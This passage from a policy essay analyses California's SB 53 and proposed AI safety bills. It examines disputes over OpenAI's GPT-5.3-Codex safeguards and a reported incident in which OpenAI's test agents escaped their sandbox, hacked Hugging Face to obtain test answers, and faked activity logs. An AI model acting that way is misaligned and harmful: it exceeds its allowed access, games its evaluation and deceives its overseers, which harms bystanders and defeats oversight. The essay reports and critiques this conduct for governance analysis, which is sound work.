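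The Office has more freedom in dealing with incident reports. The statute allows it to treat a report from a hospital as a minor addition to what companies submit, or to investigate it promptly and ask the developer for an explanation. Investigating such reports would give outsiders some informal standing, although a later director could end the practice without any change to the law. Singer and colleagues also say that California will need to ensure that government receives enough information about serious incidents, and to build up the field of independent evaluation. One of these writers now works for the Office of Emergency Services and another for Anthropic.

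*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, defends mandatory transparency as the right place to start. It argues that prescriptive rules cannot keep up with the technology, and that publication holds developers to their safety commitments. The first argument is a good reason not to put a list of tests in a statute, but a weaker objection to a board that can revise its list twice a year. The second gives an accountability reason for SB 53's requirement that developers follow their frameworks.

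SB 53 is hard to update. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The department must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, which a company would want to know when planning. But only the legislature can adopt the recommendations, so the 10^26 threshold will stay in place until it passes another law.

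### New bills in California

Two bills introduced in Sacramento on 7 December 2026 would change California's approach, though neither is law yet. Assembly Bill 1 (AB 1), the ASSURE Act, would mainly give officials more power to question and stop developers. Senate Bill 27 (SB 27), the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would set common limits on the pace of development. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), the sponsors of both include Attorney General Rob Bonta and the advocacy groups Encode AI and Secure AI Project.

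Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan argues that SB 53 leaves too much to companies' goodwill. Her *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) says it is unclear whether any of the past year's incidents met the threshold for a mandatory report. Her bill, AB 1, would cover the recent losses of control and shorten the reporting deadline from 15 days to 24 hours, or one hour if lives are at imminent risk. It would also require developers to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally, as well as before release.

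The state would assign evaluators to work inside the largest developers. A company therefore couldn't choose a lenient evaluator, which would remove part of the pressure that Arthur Andersen faced at Enron. The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to suspend a model's training, use or release. It could also order the disclosure of information about an incident, which might reach a hospital in time to be useful. Bauer-Kahan's summary does not mention any right for the hospital to request such an order or to have a refusal reviewed.

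AB 1 would also redefine large developers as companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, rather than those with $500 million of revenue. This resembles Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate companies by what they spend. But Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *RTFB* that the bill would also keep a technical threshold, but lower it to 10^25 operations. He strongly supports the bill, provided its technical problems are fixed, and thinks it would bring SB 53 closer to what it should have been.

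SB 27 would require monthly public reports on how each leading developer divides its computing power between reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers. Independent evaluators would verify the reports. The Office of Emergency Services could cap computing power for frontier research, set a minimum share for reducing risks, and make developers wait before using a new model to automate AI research. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the Office would review the cap and the waiting period every quarter, and that the senator behind the bill, Josh Becker, expects it to apply to five companies.

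This is much closer to a shared plan. Each developer would know how fast the law allowed its rivals to go, and would see verified figures every month. A company in an assurance game could slow down with some confidence that its rivals would too. The quarterly reviews resemble the planner's two fixed dates a year.

A cap on the share of computing power used for research would still let research speed up as a developer's total computing power grows. Under a 30% limit, a developer with 100 units could use 30 for research, and if it doubled its total to 200, it could use 60. The cap would also give developers a reason to classify research as something else. Mowshowitz reports that an OpenAI employee who writes as Roon supports other parts of the bill but worries about this kind of cap. Mowshowitz endorses SB 27 anyway, because he thinks AI systems could begin to improve themselves within a year.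 He says he would not have supported such a bill a year earlier, for fear that officials would implement it badly or too aggressively.

Both bills still combine coordination and accountability to some extent. The evaluators in AB 1 would make each developer more confident about its rivals' conduct, and the monthly reports in SB 27 would show the public who was spending little on safety. But developers would keep much of their discretion under AB 1, with officials watching how they used it, whereas under SB 27 officials could make some of the most valuable decisions in the industry. Any mistakes they made in setting the limits would affect every covered company at once.

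### A national rule?

Congress could override much of this. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years after enactment, it would block state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Newsweek reports that nobody has formally introduced the draft and that it could conflict with some of California's proposed requirements.

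On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and other members introduced the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill that draws on it. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would set uniform national standards for transparency, independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that depend on a developer's size. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor. Any bill that has not passed will lapse when the new Congress begins on 3 January.

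The sponsors want to avoid a patchwork of state rules, which is a coordination argument. The argument has limited force against the three enacted laws because they closely resemble one another. It will be stronger if states begin to set different limits on training or research. For example, one state might require a developer to wait 30 days before using a new model internally while another requires 90, and one might order a halt that another considers unnecessary.

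An override would also take away some people's standing to hold developers to the rules. If it covered SB 53, California's attorney general could no longer hold a developer to its framework under that law, and employees might lose the internal channel through which the developer has to answer them. A federal statute could give similar powers to federal officials, or let state attorneys general enforce the national standard. If it did neither, developers would have one clear set of rules, but fewer people would be entitled to complain when a developer broke them. The hospital's negligence claim might survive, because the draft targets laws that specifically regulate AI development, and negligence law applies to everyone.

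## What did the first alleged breaches show?

California's SB 53 had been in force for less than six weeks when a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking it by not following the company's own plan. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another company's systems, and state officials concluded that SB 53 did not require a report.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

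On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. The accompanying safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), treated the model as "High" in cybersecurity capability, a first for the company. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level, but could not rule it out.

A High rating triggers safeguards listed in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The Midas Project, which monitors whether AI companies keep their safety promises, alleged that OpenAI had left out the safeguards against misalignment. Those safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives its developer, sabotages research or hides what it can do. Because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, the group argued that OpenAI had broken state law.

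The framework deals with High cyber ability in one row of a table:

1. The first column describes the ability. The model removes existing bottlenecks to carrying out cyberattacks on a large scale.
2. The second column describes two risks. One is a large increase in ordinary cyberattacks. The other begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", and is that a model able to bypass OpenAI's controls could stop the company from tracking and reducing every other risk.
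3. The third column lists the required safeguards. They include safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", with no mention of autonomy.

OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the misalignment safeguards only for models that combine High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, which is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as those in a cyberattack, without human direction. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy.

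This reading has some support in the text. The framework calls the third column "risk-specific", and the risk with the autonomy condition is the only one in the row that misalignment safeguards would obviously address. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, written when the framework came out, said that High cyber ability would "probably" trigger the safeguards.

The critics still seem to have the better reading. A second table in the framework calls for a misalignment safeguards report when a model has long-range autonomy and a High rating in any category. The cyber row would add little to that requirement if it covered only models with long-range autonomy. The framework also lets OpenAI cite a model's lack of autonomous ability when arguing that its safeguards against misalignment are sufficient. So OpenAI could have made its point about autonomy in a safeguards report,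 with supporting evidence, instead of using it to argue that no report was needed.

OpenAI monitored how its staff used the model, but only after the fact. It concedes in the system card that this monitoring would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about whether OpenAI's framework required more.

Even on OpenAI's reading, the release depended on a judgement that was hard to check. The company said in its system card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies and the opinion of internal experts. The card also describes the model's results in simulated attacks as suggesting "improved long-horizon autonomy". Mowshowitz, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, objects that OpenAI was inconsistent. It treated the model as High for cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that out, but was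 less cautious about autonomy, which it couldn't rule out either.

### What happened to the complaint

In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, published in Fortune on 10 February, Nolan (2026) quoted OpenAI as saying it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him and that OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

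Ten months later, the public record doesn't show whether the office investigated the complaint. It may have investigated and found no breach, or decided that SB 53's small penalties didn't justify a difficult case about one line in a table. Mowshowitz, who thinks OpenAI broke the law, says he would not have delayed the release even a day to avoid the fines.

On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) announced a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets its legal obligations. This document now serves as OpenAI's framework under SB 53, while the Preparedness Framework describes the company's own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Both documents sort models by cyber ability, in very similar words. But the table in the Preparedness Framework lists required safeguards, while the corresponding table in the new document gives examples of what models at each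 level can do. In the new document's section on mitigations, OpenAI promises "appropriate" measures, tailored to the model.

Anthropic had already done something similar. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article by Gallagher from the Midas Project, reports that Anthropic published a separate compliance framework just before SB 53 took effect. The framework defined levels of risk but attached no binding safeguards to them, and Anthropic kept its more detailed commitments in a voluntary policy. Neither company has said it did this to avoid penalties, and OpenAI's document also had to satisfy European rules. But SB 53 gives developers a reason to keep their binding promises vague. Mowshowitz makes a related complaint, that SB 53 punishes OpenAI for making good commitments and for admitting that it had not met them.

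### Would a clearer plan or a stronger complaint have helped?

A planner would say that OpenAI's framework left open a question it should have settled. They would redraft it to specify whether the misalignment safeguards depend on autonomy, which test measures autonomy, and what happens when no good test exists.

But if OpenAI had done the redrafting, clearer wording would have made the release lawful without making the model any safer. OpenAI had said it would make its intended meaning more explicit, so its redraft would have added the autonomy condition to the third column. SB 53 already allowed this change. The release would then have complied with the framework, even though the same safeguards were missing.

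The planner's draft of the testing rule would have done more, because its Testing Board answers questions about the rule and publishes the answers. OpenAI would have had to ask the Board how to treat an ability the company could not measure, and the Board might have told it to assume the worst. Under SB 53, the company interprets its own plan unless the attorney general sues. Gallagher points out that no independent body can resolve such disputes before a model ships.

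On the accountability view, the problem is that the Midas Project could complain but could not require an answer. OpenAI replied to Fortune but chose which questions to answer. The Midas Project had no right to see the evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, or to learn whether the attorney general would act. An accountability theorist would give it, or a similar party, standing to demand both.

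Even the draft written to confer standing would not have helped the Midas Project directly, because it lets essential services, employees and the attorney general question a developer, but not watchdog groups. If the legislature had added watchdog groups, OpenAI would still have had 30 days to reply, and the model was already on sale. Outsiders learned of the missing safeguards from a report that OpenAI published with the release. To delay the release, someone would have had to object earlier, and only OpenAI's employees and anyone else who had seen the evidence in advance could have done so.

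Probably neither remedy alone would have delayed the release. A right to an answer would still have been useful afterwards, because it could have forced OpenAI to explain by March how it judged autonomy and what it would do when a model had it, which had become an urgent question by July.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an intruder had broken into its systems. The following week, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability, and they had left the closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face to get the test answers. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and ended the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own work.

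SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell the public about the break-in. A developer has to report loss of control of a model to the state's Office of Emergency Services only if it causes death or injury. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, a deputy director of the Office said the break-in "did not meet the threshold" (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Mission Local). The Office later told Mission Local, a news site, that the law was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. The law also did not cover the similar incidents that Anthropic and Meta disclosed that summer.

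The Office's conclusion may be less secure than it sounds. SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The law excludes tests designed to provoke such deception. KQED reports that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI was testing its models' hacking. In late August, the research group METR reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like deception of the developer. Officials could still reasonably decide that this did not show a large enough increase in catastrophic risk, but the deputy director spoke before METR's report came out, and the Office has not addressed the point in its published remarks.

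A developer also has to follow its framework whether or not an incident is reportable. OpenAI's new framework applies its procedures to some internal uses of models, where the risk comes from models circumventing oversight. The attorney general could therefore ask whether OpenAI followed those procedures before the break-in.

The February question arises again under the older framework. Even OpenAI's narrower reading called for misalignment safeguards when a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy. In Nolan (2026), *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…*, Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, notes that these models operated on their own over a weekend and asks where the safeguards were. Other experts thought the models had reached the framework's highest level, "Critical", at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it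 specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about this, but promised a technical report after its review. Johnston acknowledged that the wording of the Critical threshold was also open to dispute. By then, however, the Preparedness Framework was no longer OpenAI's framework for the purposes of SB 53, so breaking a promise in it might not breach the statute.

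### Who could make OpenAI answer?

Some officials had the power to demand answers under other laws. In August, a coalition of 15 states wrote to OpenAI demanding transparency and accountability, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the states also demanded that OpenAI stop the testing that had led to the break-in. On 21 August, Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena, according to the Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). He is investigating whether OpenAI violated the state's consumer protection laws.

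By early September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had announced an investigation into OpenAI. He also had influence over the company independent of SB 53. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing a Politico report, explains that he had approved OpenAI's corporate restructuring the year before under a binding agreement that required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model.

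These investigations give some support to Dickinson's preference for general law, since consumer protection statutes let officials investigate an event that the special statute's reporting rule did not cover. It is less clear that the investigations will succeed, because Hugging Face was harmed as a bystander, not as a purchaser of the models that attacked it, and a court may doubt that this is a consumer protection case.

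Other attempts to get information from OpenAI also showed the difference between requesting records and having the power to demand them. Members of Congress asked the company for important records with little success, according to Mission Local. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, got access, but on OpenAI's terms. They could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to investigate how effective the company's safeguards had been, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. A supervisor with a statutory right to the records would not have had to accept those limits.

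### Wiener and OpenAI on changing the law

In July, Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still thought the law was strong, though he didn't consider the work finished. By September he was arguing that Governor Newsom should have signed SB 1047, the stricter bill Wiener wrote in 2024. He told Mission Local that the earlier bill would have covered the break-in, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". He said people had called the bill's supporters doomers, and "it turns out we were right". Newsom's office answered that the governor had signed SB 53, which was designed to be updated as threats changed.

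Wiener was running for Congress when he said this, and nobody can know for certain what SB 1047 would have done. Its requirements for outside audits and a way to shut models down seem relevant, but an auditor who visited in January might have found nothing wrong, and a shutdown switch helps only if people know they need to use it. A duty to take reasonable care would at least have allowed officials to ask whether OpenAI should have acted on what it saw in May.

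OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, supported SB 53 only after Newsom had signed it. On 21 August, the company asked California to strengthen SB 53. The proposed changes, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another company's security controls and compromise its confidential information. Developers would also have to improve security throughout development so that models could not get around internal controls.

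This is close to what a planner would recommend, because it would apply the same precautions to every large developer at the stage where SB 53 had a gap. It would also reassure a developer in an assurance game. OpenAI says its new safeguards have caused great cost and delays to its research. These would be easier to bear if rivals had to adopt the same safeguards. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes a less favorable view from Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems. He thinks the costs could protect established companies from smaller competitors, though he accepts that the precautions may also be necessary. SB 53's revenue threshold would spare most small companies unless legislators lowered it.

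The passage Engadget quotes calls for monitoring and better security but does not specify whom a developer should tell when the monitoring finds something. On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive had called for a law forcing AI companies to disclose such attacks. One statute could include both changes, but the developer asked for a better procedure and the victim asked for a right to be told, much as the two views would predict. However, OpenAI moved some way towards outside checks in September by endorsing four California bills, including one on independent risk assessments and another on standards for AI auditors (listed by Nair for the news site Forkast).

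### Which remedy would have prevented the break-in?

The testing rule would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's models carried it out during the kind of test that the rule requires, and OpenAI had not yet released one of them. A planner would have to add rules for running the tests safely.

The planner's draft also requires developers to report serious incidents and near misses within seven days of discovery. If that period began when OpenAI realised that its models had attacked Hugging Face, the report would have made little difference, because the company announced the attack soon afterwards. If the irregular activity in May had counted as a near miss, the Incident Office could have warned other developers well before the attack became public, and its questions might have led OpenAI to investigate sooner. But engineers who did not understand the significance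 of the activity might not have reported it.

Compulsory monitoring has the same weakness. OpenAI already had some warning signs and carried on. In a later policy statement, OpenAI lists "clearer rules for when to escalate concerns" among its new precautions, which suggests that noticing a problem had not been enough. A rule requiring the company to suspend a test after certain warning signs until a named person had explained them would have had a better chance of working. But such a rule works only if somebody can insist on the explanation.

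An accountability theorist would start with Hugging Face, which had no right under SB 53 to a warning, an explanation or compensation. The draft written to confer standing would have extended OpenAI's duty of care to its tests as well as its releases. If the break-in was serious enough to count, OpenAI would have had to prove that it took reasonable care, given what it knew or should have known in May. This would have changed what happened after the attack, but it could have prevented the attack only by making OpenAI more careful beforehand or by letting an employee who noticed the activity report it to the Safety Inspector. For such a report to stop the attack, the draft would need an amendment, because it allows the Inspector to halt a release but not a test.

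The case for each remedy depends on why OpenAI carried on after May. If its staff misread the signs, better monitoring and clear rules for suspending a test would probably have helped most. If some of them understood the danger and managers overruled them, the company needed someone it could not overrule. If the misalignment safeguards at issue in February would have stopped the agents, enforcing the old framework might have been enough. METR and Redwood Research might have been able to tell which of these is true, but they had agreed not to investigate certain subjects, including OpenAI's safeguards and its response to the warnings.
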